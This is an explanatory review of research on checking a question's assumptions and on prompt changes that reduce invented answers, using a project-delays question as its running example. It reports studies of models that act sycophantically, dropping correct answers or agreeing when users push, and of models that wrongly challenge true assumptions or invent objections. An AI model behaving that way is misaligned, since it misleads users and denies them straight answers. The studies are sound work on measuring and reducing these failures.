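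## Does checking a question's assumptions first prevent invented matches?

A question about a project record is easier to check than one about a chatbot's habits, because there is a document to compare it with. Before the model answers, software can test whether the record supports the user's assumptions. Researchers developed this method, called presupposition checking, for questions such as "Which linguist invented the lightbulb?", which wrongly assumes that a linguist did. Models that reason before answering may need it too, since those tested in *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* failed to challenge 26% to 42% of false claims.

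The experiments on presupposition checking tested questions containing false assumptions, not example lists, so any claim about how a check would handle a list is an inference from how the method works.

### Extract, verify, explain

In *Which Linguist Invented the Lightbulb?*, Kim, Pavlick and colleagues (2021) divided the job of checking a question's assumptions into three steps. First, a program looks for words and constructions that trigger presuppositions. From "Which linguist invented the lightbulb?" it extracts "some linguist invented the lightbulb", and from a question about Ecuador's flag it extracts "Ecuador has a flag". From the word "the" it extracts two presuppositions, that the thing exists and that the context contains only one such thing.

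The second step compares each presupposition with a source, which in this study was one Wikipedia article per question. The researchers split the article into sentences and had a model judge whether at least one supported the presupposition. In the third step, the program fills in a template that begins "This question is unanswerable because we could not verify that". The researchers preferred "could not verify" to "it is false" because another document might support the presupposition. The same caution applies to the project record, since a record that doesn't mention deliveries doesn't show that they all arrived on time.

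Five people compared responses to 100 questions with failed presuppositions. They preferred an explanation that named the presupposition to a bare statement that the question was unanswerable. But the researchers wrote the explanations by hand, so the result shows how much people would value a checker that made no mistakes.

About 83% of the extracted presuppositions were valid, and verifying them was even harder. The best verifier was right 79% of the time, compared with 78% for a program that always gave the more common of the two verdicts.

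### What the check does with the delays question

The table applies the three steps to the question "What caused the delays, such as late deliveries, software faults or permit problems?" The record lists staff illness as the only cause.

| Part of the question | What a strict checker extracts | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "What caused" | Something caused the delays | Supported |
| "the delays" | There were delays | Supported |
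| "such as late deliveries, software faults or permit problems" | Nothing | No check |

The question passes the check, so the model receives it unchanged and can still answer "staff illness and a customs hold". The list of triggers that Kim and colleagues used doesn't include "such as", and it shouldn't, because giving late deliveries as an example doesn't presuppose them.

The check would be more useful for a question like "I know late deliveries were one cause; what were the others?" The verb "know", like "discover" and "find out", presupposes that what follows it is true. A checker that read the whole message would extract "late deliveries were one cause" and find nothing in the record to support it. Strict checking could therefore catch a false claim about late deliveries but miss them in an example list.

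The check could also fail to catch that a record gives no cause for the delays. A lenient verifier would accept the assumption that something caused them, and the model would then have to detect on its own that the record doesn't contain the answer.

### Reading more into a question

A checker that looks beyond what a question strictly presupposes might notice the example list. In *Identifying and Answering Questions with False Assumptions*, Wang and Blanco (2025) had GPT-4o write down everything the asker seemed to believe, including beliefs the wording didn't strictly presuppose. For example, "How can we see the moon in the middle of the day?" correctly presupposes that the moon is sometimes visible by day, but it also suggests a false belief that the moon should appear only at night. A checker limited to strict presuppositions would miss that belief.

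GPT-4o found 4.7 assumptions per question on average. The software checked each one separately and flagged the question if any of them failed.

For the delays question, the result would depend on how the model worded the assumption. "Late deliveries can cause delays" is true in general, so checking it would achieve nothing. "Late deliveries were among the causes" has no support in the record, so the checking software would flag the question and attribute to the user a belief they may not hold. That could still keep the model from repeating the example, since the check would show that the record doesn't mention late deliveries. But the model could also leave out staff illness if it spent its whole answer correcting the user about deliveries, software and permits. Checking either version wouldn't catch an invented customs hold, because the question doesn't mention one.

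Another variant turns the question into a single statement and checks whether the statement is true. "When did the San Andreas Fault last erupt?" becomes "The San Andreas Fault has erupted before", which is false. GPT-4o usually did worse with the statement than with the original question, which Wang and Blanco attribute to the statement losing information about what the person believed. An example list would make the conversion harder, because "Something such as late deliveries caused the delays" is neither clearly true nor clearly false when the real cause was staff illness.

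Checking assumptions one by one helped GPT-4o on FalseQA, a benchmark of questions that people wrote to test for false assumptions, but made little difference on (QA)², which consists of real search queries. On FalseQA, GPT-4o correctly sorted 73.8% of questions into those with and without false assumptions when it judged each question as a whole, 82.9% when it checked the assumptions one by one, and 86.0% when it also had passages from Wikipedia. On (QA)², the figures were 72.3%, 71.4% and 73.9%.

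In 87.5% of the remaining errors on FalseQA, the method flagged a question that had no false assumption, although such questions made up only half of the benchmark. Wang and Blanco suspect that the odd wording of some questions caused these errors. For instance, "What is the length of the arm?" was a repaired version of "What is the length of the air?"

### Prompts, training and attention heads

In the simplest variant, a developer adds a sentence to the system prompt (the model's standing instructions) telling the model to look for errors in the question before answering. In prompt tuning, software repeatedly rewrites those instructions and keeps the versions that score best on sample questions. Fine-tuning trains the model itself on questions with false assumptions, paired with good corrections. Yuan and colleagues took another approach, switching off the attention heads that carry false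 details into the answer.

In *From Passive Response to Proactive Correction*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) describe DEDUCE, a more elaborate method that adds a debate. A model first lists the errors in a question. One role then drafts a plan for the reply, a second criticises the draft, and a third settles any disagreement. The critic also checks for overcorrection, where the plan rejects something true. The researchers also trained models to do this without the separate prompts.

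DEDUCE improved both accuracy and the correction of errors on three benchmarks. The three new measures introduced with it cover only questions that contain an error, so a model that challenged everything would do well on them.

### Better with false assumptions, worse with true ones

In August 2026, Wang, Shwartz and Gonen (2026), in *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About*, measured what these methods do to ordinary questions. They used four benchmarks that contain both true- and false-presupposition questions:

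- Cancer-Myth, questions about cancer that a model wrote and physicians verified
- (QA)², the search queries that Wang and Blanco also used
- Syn-QA², artificial questions such as "Which year did Anne Frank give birth to Johann Wolfgang von Goethe?"
- *CREPE* (2022), questions from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations

The tests covered Gemini 3 Flash and four smaller open-weight models from the Gemma, Llama, Qwen and Olmo families. Depending on the test, a model was given no outside evidence, the four most relevant passages or all the available passages, and Gemini could also search the web.

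Gemini 3 Flash then scored every response from 1 to 5. If the question had a false presupposition, a response earned a 5 for clearly correcting the user. If the presupposition was true, a response earned a 5 for answering without challenging the user's assumptions. Three graduate students also scored a sample of responses from three of the benchmarks, and Gemini's scores were at least as close to the students' consensus as an individual student's scores usually were.

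The table shows the percentage of Gemini's own responses that earned a 5 on Cancer-Myth, without outside evidence. There were 100 questions of each kind.

| Method | False-presupposition questions | True-presupposition questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Answer directly | 29 | 100 |
| System prompt that asks for errors | 54 | 55 |
| Ask first whether the question has a false assumption | 92 | 5 |
| Extract presuppositions and check each one | 57 | 63 |
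| Extract presuppositions, then write feedback and a plan | 87 | 55 |
| Turn the question into a statement first | 84 | 53 |
| Prompt tuned on false-presupposition questions | 97 | 21 |
| Prompt tuned on both kinds | 50 | 96 |

In almost every test across models and benchmarks, the methods that improved responses to questions with false presuppositions worsened responses to questions with true ones. The prompt tuned on both kinds of question came closest to avoiding this trade-off, raising the share of good corrections by 21 percentage points and lowering the share of normal answers by only 4.

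Fine-tuning produced the most extreme result. After it, Qwen2.5 7B earned a 5 on 62% of the false-presupposition questions about cancer, up from 1%, but got the lowest mark on every true-presupposition question. The model may have learned to correct any question about cancer, because every cancer question in its training data had a false presupposition. Cancer-Myth has no reference answers for true-presupposition questions, so Wang and colleagues took those training examples from a collection on other subjects. On *CREPE*, where both kinds of training question included forum questions, fine-tuning made the model slightly worse at both.

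Switching off attention heads barely changed Qwen's performance on Cancer-Myth. The researchers used heads that Yuan and colleagues had found with questions about films, so searching for new heads on each benchmark might have worked better.

The marks for true-presupposition questions record whether the model challenged the user, not whether its answer was correct. This matters for example lists because an invented match can earn the same mark as a correct answer. "Staff illness and a customs hold" would earn a 5 because it answers the delays question directly. The 100% for direct answering therefore means that Gemini never objected without cause, but it does not measure how many of Gemini's answers contained inventions.

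### Why true assumptions fail the check

To find the weak step, Wang and colleagues skipped extraction and gave the models correct lists of presuppositions to verify. The table shows two models' results on Syn-QA², in percent.

| Model | Evidence | False presuppositions rejected | True presuppositions accepted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3 8B | None | 96.0 | 22.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | Four passages | 95.0 | 44.3 |
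| Llama 3 8B | All passages | 99.0 | 12.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | None | 92.3 | 74.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Four passages | 95.0 | 67.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Web search | 93.7 | 76.3 |

A checker that rejected everything would score 100% in the first column of results and 0% in the second, and Llama's scores were close to those. According to Wang and colleagues, the models tend to reject whatever they can't confirm. The instructions may have encouraged this, because the model had to reply "true" or "false" and could not answer "could not verify", as the 2021 system could.

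Gemini did much worse on Cancer-Myth, where it accepted only 31% of the true presuppositions even with web search. Many Cancer-Myth questions include details of a patient's own situation, such as a relative's diagnosis or an oncologist's advice, which no website could confirm.

Wagner (2026), in *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, found the same pattern with a simple instruction to point out false assumptions. Llama 3.1 8B explicitly challenged none of 120 false-presupposition questions from *CREPE* when the prompt only asked for an answer. With the instruction, it challenged 74% of them, but also 57% of 120 questions that had no false assumptions. Some of the objections were themselves invented, such as "Neosporin is not an antibiotic". Qwen2.5 7B challenged 76% of the false-presupposition questions and 78% of the others, so its objections did not separate the two groups. Wagner concludes that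 the instruction made the models more likely to object but no better at picking out the questions that called for it.

### How often would a rejection be right?

False presuppositions are far more common in many benchmarks than in ordinary conversations. Wang and colleagues labelled 100 questions from WildChat, a collection of conversations between users and ChatGPT, and found that about 13% contained a false presupposition.

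With only 100 questions, the margin of error is about 6.6 points, so the true rate could be anywhere from 6% to 20%. The researchers also discarded questions they couldn't label without specialist knowledge, and those may contain more false assumptions than the rest.

Other sources give different rates. In *CREPE*, 25% of the forum questions had a false presupposition. Wang and colleagues also cite 21% from the 2021 study by Kim and colleagues, but that is a share of the unanswerable questions, which made up about half of the collection. Of all the questions, the share would be nearer 11%.

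Wang and colleagues used the 13% to calculate an expected score for each method:

expected score = 0.13 × average mark on false-presupposition questions + 0.87 × average mark on true-presupposition questions

They found that direct answering did best by this measure. Its lead on Cancer-Myth was tiny, at least for Gemini. Direct answering and the prompt tuned on both kinds of question each scored about 4.65 out of 5, averaged over the four kinds of evidence.

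Counting individual questions shows why the rate matters so much. Suppose users ask 1,000 questions with one presupposition each, and 13% of the presuppositions are false. That makes 130 false ones and 870 true ones. If a checker is as accurate as Gemini was on Syn-QA² with web search, then

correct rejections = 130 × 0.937 ≈ 122

wrong rejections = 870 × (1 − 0.763) ≈ 206

The checker catches nearly all the false presuppositions, but about 63% of its rejections would be wrong. For nine out of ten rejections to be right, it would have to accept about 98.4% of the true presuppositions.

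Most questions have more than one presupposition, and each is another chance to make a mistake. If a question has three true presuppositions and the checker's errors are independent, the chance that it wrongly rejects at least one is

1 − 0.763³ ≈ 0.56

or 56%. With 4.7 assumptions, the average in Wang and Blanco's study, it would be about 72%.

These calculations combine a rate from real conversations with accuracies from artificial questions, which may be easier or harder to check. The errors are also probably not independent. A checker that lacks evidence about an obscure subject may well reject all three presuppositions, and if its errors always occurred together, the chance of a wrong rejection would stay at 24%. A wrong rejection also doesn't always ruin the response, because the model that writes it may ignore the checker.

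The comparison also has to account for how the model behaves when it doesn't check assumptions first. On Syn-QA², Gemini already corrected most false presuppositions when it answered directly, and it sometimes objected to true ones. The table applies its marks with web search to the same 1,000 questions. It counts a response with the top mark as a correct challenge, and a response with the lowest mark on a true-presupposition question as a wrong challenge.

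| Method | Correct challenges, out of 130 | Wrong challenges, out of 870 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Answer directly | 116 | 70 |
| Extract presuppositions and check each one | 121 | 200 |

The check corrects about 5 more false presuppositions and wrongly challenges about 130 more people.

### What could change the balance?

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the rate of false presuppositions may be higher in fields such as medicine and law, where users often lack the knowledge to notice a mistake. The results in the Cancer-Myth table make it possible to estimate how high it would need to be. When Gemini answered directly, its average mark was 2.19 on false-presupposition questions and 5.00 on true ones. When it extracted the presuppositions and wrote feedback and a plan, the averages were 4.52 and 3.64. The two methods break even at a rate p where

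p × (4.52 − 2.19) = (1 − p) × (5.00 − 3.64)

so p is about 37%. For the prompt tuned on both kinds of question, the break-even rate is only about 12%.

The expected score gives equal weight to a point lost on either kind of question. But a needless objection might only annoy someone asking about a film, while a missed error about cancer treatment could harm a patient. If points lost on questions with false presuppositions counted twice as much, the break-even rate would fall from 37% to about 23%.

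Better evidence could improve the check. Wang and colleagues note that their passages came only from Wikipedia and the benchmarks' own sources, and may have lacked what the checker needed. In Wang and Blanco's experiments, GPT-4o correctly sorted 76.5% of the (QA)² questions when given automatically retrieved passages, and 86.0% when given evidence chosen by people. Only half of those questions had false assumptions, so simply rejecting more questions can't explain the gain. Some of the automatically retrieved passages were no help. For example, the software retrieved text about open houses held by landlords for the question "How to open the door in the house?"

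A short project record avoids much of this difficulty. The software doesn't have to search for evidence, and it should leave out any claim the record doesn't support. Verification might therefore be more accurate for such records than for general knowledge. None of the four benchmarks includes questions about a private document, so the 76.3% may not apply.

It might also help to check only the questions that seem doubtful. Wagner trained a probe to recognise false presuppositions from a model's activations, and added the instruction to challenge them only to questions the probe flagged. Llama challenged 42% of the false-presupposition questions and 14% of the others, compared with 74% and 57% when it always had the instruction. Adding the instruction to the same number of randomly chosen questions gave 26% and 20%, so the probe did more than limit how often the model objected.

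At a rate of 13%, the probe would lead to about 55 correct and 122 wrong challenges per 1,000 questions, compared with 96 correct and 496 wrong for the instruction alone. A correct challenge can still come with a wrong explanation. When Llama always had the instruction and explicitly challenged a false presupposition, an automatic comparison confirmed its correction only 53% of the time, though it sometimes missed valid corrections that were worded differently.

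## Which changes to the prompt or the procedure reduce invented matches?

Checking a question's assumptions can miss an example list. Other remedies are to reword the question, test each item in the answer, or let the model answer "none". Anyone can try these, but switching off attention heads requires access to the model's internals.

Of the studies described here, only the diabetes care study by Ronaghi and colleagues used example lists, and it reported no error rates. Applying the other results to example lists is an inference.

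### Telling the model that it may answer "none"

*Prompting as Probing* (Alivanistos, Báez Santamaría and colleagues, 2022) describes an early test in which GPT-3 had to list facts, such as the countries that border a given country. Some of the correct lists were empty, because some countries, such as Fiji, have no land borders. The prompts contained four demonstrations, including some with empty answers, which the researchers wrote as either an empty pair of brackets or the word "None".

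"None" improved the results for three of the five kinds of list that could be empty. For parent companies, the share of correct answers that GPT-3 found rose from 60% to 78%, or by about nine of the 50 companies. For places of death, the share fell from 82% to 78%, or by only two of the 50 people.

In *The Curious Case of Hallucinatory (Un)answerability*, Slobodkin, Goldman and colleagues (2023) asked three models questions about passages of text, using two prompts. One prompt only asked for an answer, and the other also told the model what to reply if the question was unanswerable. The added instruction raised the F1 score for recognising unanswerable questions by between 37 and 80 points. The largest gain was on real Google searches, where Flan-T5's score rose from 5.7 to 85.6.

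For those searches, the researchers made a question unanswerable by pairing it with a paragraph that was similar in meaning but didn't contain the answer. A project record that discusses the delays without giving a cause is a similar case. The models also seemed to have much of the information they needed without the hint, since a simple classifier could identify the unanswerable questions from the models' activations under the plain prompt, with F1 scores above 75.

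The hint also lowered the models' F1 scores by an average of 8.3% on questions that did have an answer. About 69% of the Google questions in the test were unanswerable, which made the hint look especially useful. People who paste in a record probably expect it to contain the answer, and if they are usually right, this drop matters more for them than it did in the test.

Newer models vary in how they respond to an instruction to admit when the answer is not in the text. In *Not All Needles Are Found*, Ebrahimzadeh and Salili (2026) hid invented facts in shortened versions of Balzac's novels and asked four models about them. One prompt asked for the most logical answer, and the other added this instruction. In the table, a faithfulness score of 100% means the model made nothing up.

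| Model | Faithfulness, plain prompt | Faithfulness, with instruction | Stated facts found, plain prompt | Stated facts found, with instruction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 mini | 74.1 | 89.8 | 96.4 | 90.3 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 86.7 | 91.2 | 99.4 | 98.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.5 | 87.0 | 98.4 | 98.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 83.2 | 82.4 | 78.7 | 78.8 |

Only GPT-5 mini changed much. It gained 15.7 points in faithfulness and lost 6.1 points on stated facts. If both kinds of error are equally bad, the instruction pays off for this model when the share of questions without an answer, u, satisfies

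15.7 × u > 6.1 × (1 − u)

so u has to be above 28%. With the longest text GPT-5 mini could take, the gain and the loss were both 17 points, and the break-even share was 50%. A short project record should be easier, since even the shortest texts in this test ran to more than 10,000 tokens.

### When permission to stop doesn't help

Ivgi and colleagues got a much worse result with their lists of trivia. They showed pretrained models three easy lists that stopped when the true answers ran out. Llama 2 and Llama 3 then stopped often, but the Pythia and OLMo models stopped only slightly more often than before and still invented more than seven items per list on average. The researchers also told models trained as assistants to list only facts they were sure of and to stop when they couldn't recall any more. Nearly all of them invented more items than they had without the instruction.

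In the studies by Slobodkin and colleagues and by Ebrahimzadeh and Salili, the models could search a text for the answer, whereas those in the trivia test had to estimate how reliable their own memory was. So "list only what the record states" is probably a better instruction than "list only what you are sure of". The models' age may also matter, since all date from 2024 or earlier.

A hint that is too strong can also do harm. In tests by Ling and colleagues, proposing "unknown" as the answer made models give it even when the question had a definite answer. Telling the model what to write if the record gives no cause is a weaker hint, because it applies only then.

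### Rewording the question

In *Ask Don't Tell*, Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (2026) found that three models were much less sycophantic when users asked a question than when they stated an opinion. They started with 40 debatable questions, such as whether couples who share a mother tongue have stronger bonds, and turned each into statements of varying certainty. Two models graded the answers for flattery, excessive agreement and similar faults.

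The researchers then tried turning the statements back into questions. In one version, a separate model rewrote the statement and passed on only the question. In the other, a single model rewrote the statement and answered it in the same conversation. The table gives their statistical estimates, where a lower number means less sycophancy.

| Remedy | Estimate |
| --- | --- |
| None | 1.13 |
| Instruction not to be sycophantic | 0.51 |
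| The same model rewrites the statement, then answers | 0.16 |
| A separate model rewrites the statement first | −0.55 |

The separate rewriting step probably worked best because the answering model never saw the user's opinion. It requires an extra model run for every message. The study's questions had no clear right answers, so it doesn't show that the replies became more accurate.

The method would suit "I know late deliveries were one cause; what were the others?", which could become "Were late deliveries one of the causes, and were there any others?" It wouldn't help much with "What caused the delays, such as late deliveries?", which is already a question. For that question, the rewriting model would need another instruction to replace the examples with a description of the kind of answer the user wants. Dubois and colleagues didn't test that, and it could backfire if the user's wording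 contains real information, such as a detail from a delivery log.

Bhalla and Gligorić left the user's wording alone and changed how the model reasoned about it. Their prompt contained ten worked examples and took the model through five steps:

1. Identify what the user suggests.
2. Consider the answer if the user had suggested the opposite.
3. Reason from general knowledge.
4. Give the answer that would follow without the user's suggestion.
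5. Weigh these and answer.

On debate questions, this left Claude Opus 4.6 with a score of 0.02 when the user sounded certain, meaning the direction of the push made almost no difference. Just telling models not to be sycophantic was unreliable and made Llama 4 Scout more sycophantic. The five steps also failed on some models. Gemma 3 4B still chose a position about 2.3 times as often when a confident user pushed towards it as when the user pushed away from it, and Claude Haiku 4.5 leaned further against the user than before. In a separate test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 still responded to real evidence while using the five steps, so they did not simply make it ignore the user.

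Some of the benefit may have come from reasoning of any kind, since the models had to answer in a single token when they didn't use the five steps. The five steps also use more tokens in both the prompt and the answer.

An example list has no obvious opposite, so a model could instead consider what it would have answered if the user had given different examples, such as "staff shortages or budget cuts". It would then recheck any cause that appears with only one of the two lists. This adaptation is untested.

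### Checking each item separately

Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023), in *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, had a model check its own answer in four steps:

1. Draft an answer.
2. Write questions that would test the claims in the draft.
3. Answer those questions.
4. Write a final answer that takes the results into account.

For instance, ChatGPT included Hillary Clinton when asked for politicians born in New York. When asked separately where she was born, it correctly answered Chicago, so the final list did not include her.

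The researchers tested the method on 56 questions of this kind, using Llama 65B, a model from 2023. The table shows the average number of items per answer.

| Method | Correct items | Wrong items | Share of items that were correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Draft only | 0.59 | 2.95 | 17% |
| Checks in the same prompt as the draft | 0.41 | 0.98 | 29% |
| Checks in a prompt without the draft | 0.38 | 0.68 | 36% |

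Hiding the draft from the model helped because models tend to repeat earlier mistakes that are in their context. The best version removed 77% of the wrong items but also 36% of the correct ones, and nearly two-thirds of the remaining items were wrong.

The form of the checking question seems to matter. On a harder set of lists, 22% of the items were correct after checking with open questions, compared with 19% after yes-or-no questions. That gap is small for a test of 55 questions, but Dhuliawala and colleagues also noticed that ChatGPT tended to agree with a claim when they asked it to confirm one. Alivanistos and colleagues had GPT-3 label each item it had listed as true or false, and 39% of the items removed as false were correct. "What is in the record about customs?" is therefore probably a better check than "Did a customs hold cause the delays?"

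The model also needs access to the record when it answers these questions. Llama 65B had to rely on its memory, which contains nothing about a private project. Even in a test on biographies of public figures, where the method did better overall than the search-based chatbot PerplexityAI, PerplexityAI was more accurate about very rare facts.

Each item requires another run of the model, although the runs can happen at the same time. The method also doesn't catch omissions. If the draft lists only late deliveries as a cause, the checks may remove that cause, but none of them will cover staff illness.

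### Why a genuine quotation can support a false claim

Requiring a quotation for each item also ties an answer to its source. Ronaghi and colleagues found that this reduced hallucinations in their interview analysis, though they didn't say by how much. A script like theirs, which looks up each quotation in the source, takes almost no compute.

The script can't check whether the quoted words support the claim. When GPT-4o and a human researcher picked the same quotations from the interviews, GPT-4o often overinterpreted them and treated one person's remark as true of the whole health centre. The team used GPT-4o's summaries mainly to find relevant passages, then often went back to the transcripts.

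The table shows how this could happen with a longer, invented project record. All three quotations would pass the script's test.

| Quotation | The model's claim | Why the claim is false |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "The tiles arrived a week late" | Late deliveries delayed the project | The next sentence says that the tilers weren't due for another month |
| "still waiting for a permit" | Permit problems delayed the project | The full sentence is about the site next door |
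| "A customs hold could cost us a week" | A customs hold delayed the project by a week | The sentence describes a risk, not something that happened |

An example list could make these mistakes more likely, because a model looking for late deliveries will pick out any sentence that mentions one. To catch them, someone has to check the surrounding text for the cause of the delay. A second model could do this if it saw the passage but not the first model's claim, much as the checks worked better without the draft.

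Readers don't reliably notice such errors unaided. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors in Scholarly Question-Answering* (2026), experts assessed a system that answers questions about research papers. At first they rarely noticed invented details in its citations, and one expert did only because the system got the expert's own name wrong. More of them found such errors once they had a list of error types to look for, and they also found information attributed to the wrong paper.

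### Interviewing a model like a witness

The cognitive interview, a police interviewing procedure that psychologists developed in 1984, keeps suggestions out of a witness's first account. The witness describes everything they remember without interruption. The interviewer asks about particular details only afterward, building on what the witness has said.

Witnesses interviewed with this method usually report more correct details than in a standard police interview, but a pooled analysis of many studies found that their accuracy was almost the same. The extra details come partly from memory techniques, such as picturing the scene again or telling the story in a different order. A model with the record in its prompt has no scene to picture, and telling it to report everything, however minor, might only make it pad its answer.

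The order of the questions could still be useful, because a list that the user hasn't sent yet can't influence the model's first answer. The following procedure is a proposal that none of these studies tested:

1. Ask what caused the delays, without examples.
2. Save the answer.
3. Start a new conversation for each example and ask what the record says about it.
4. Add an example to the saved answer only if the record says that it delayed the project.

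The new conversations matter because models easily abandon answers they have already given. In experiments by Yao and colleagues, models changed most of their correct answers after a user suggested a different one. The last step also makes this procedure stricter than asking with and without examples and pooling the answers, because pooling keeps every false match.

With three examples, the model reads the record four times instead of once. This takes little compute for a one-page record but a lot for a thousand-page archive. Each extra question also adds a chance of error. If the model wrongly confirms an absent cause 5% of the time, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false match among three examples is about 14%. A user who gave the examples only to show what kind of answer they wanted is therefore better off stopping after the first question.

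### A better question about the delays

The original question was "What caused the delays, such as late deliveries, software faults or permit problems?" Its list told the model to name concrete events and to include problems caused by outside bodies. A description can say the same without naming a possible answer:

> What causes of the delays does this record give? Name specific events or problems, whether they arose inside or outside the project team. For each one, quote the passage that says it caused a delay. There may be one cause, several or none. If the record gives none, answer "none stated".

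Each part has a purpose and a possible cost.

| Part of the question | Purpose | Possible cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "does this record give" | Limits the answer to the record | The model won't mention likely causes that nobody wrote down |
| "specific events or problems, whether they arose inside or outside the project team" | Replaces the examples | A description may be less clear than an example |
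| "quote the passage that says it caused a delay" | Lets the user check each cause | The model may leave out a cause that the record only implies |
| "one cause, several or none" | Removes the suggestion that there must be several | The model may stop too soon |
| "answer 'none stated'" | Gives the model something to write when no cause fits | The model may miss a cause that is there |

No study has tested this wording either. For the original record, the right answer is staff illness, along with the line that mentions it. If the user still suspects the deliveries, they can open a new conversation and ask, "What does this record say about deliveries?", to which the right answer is "nothing".
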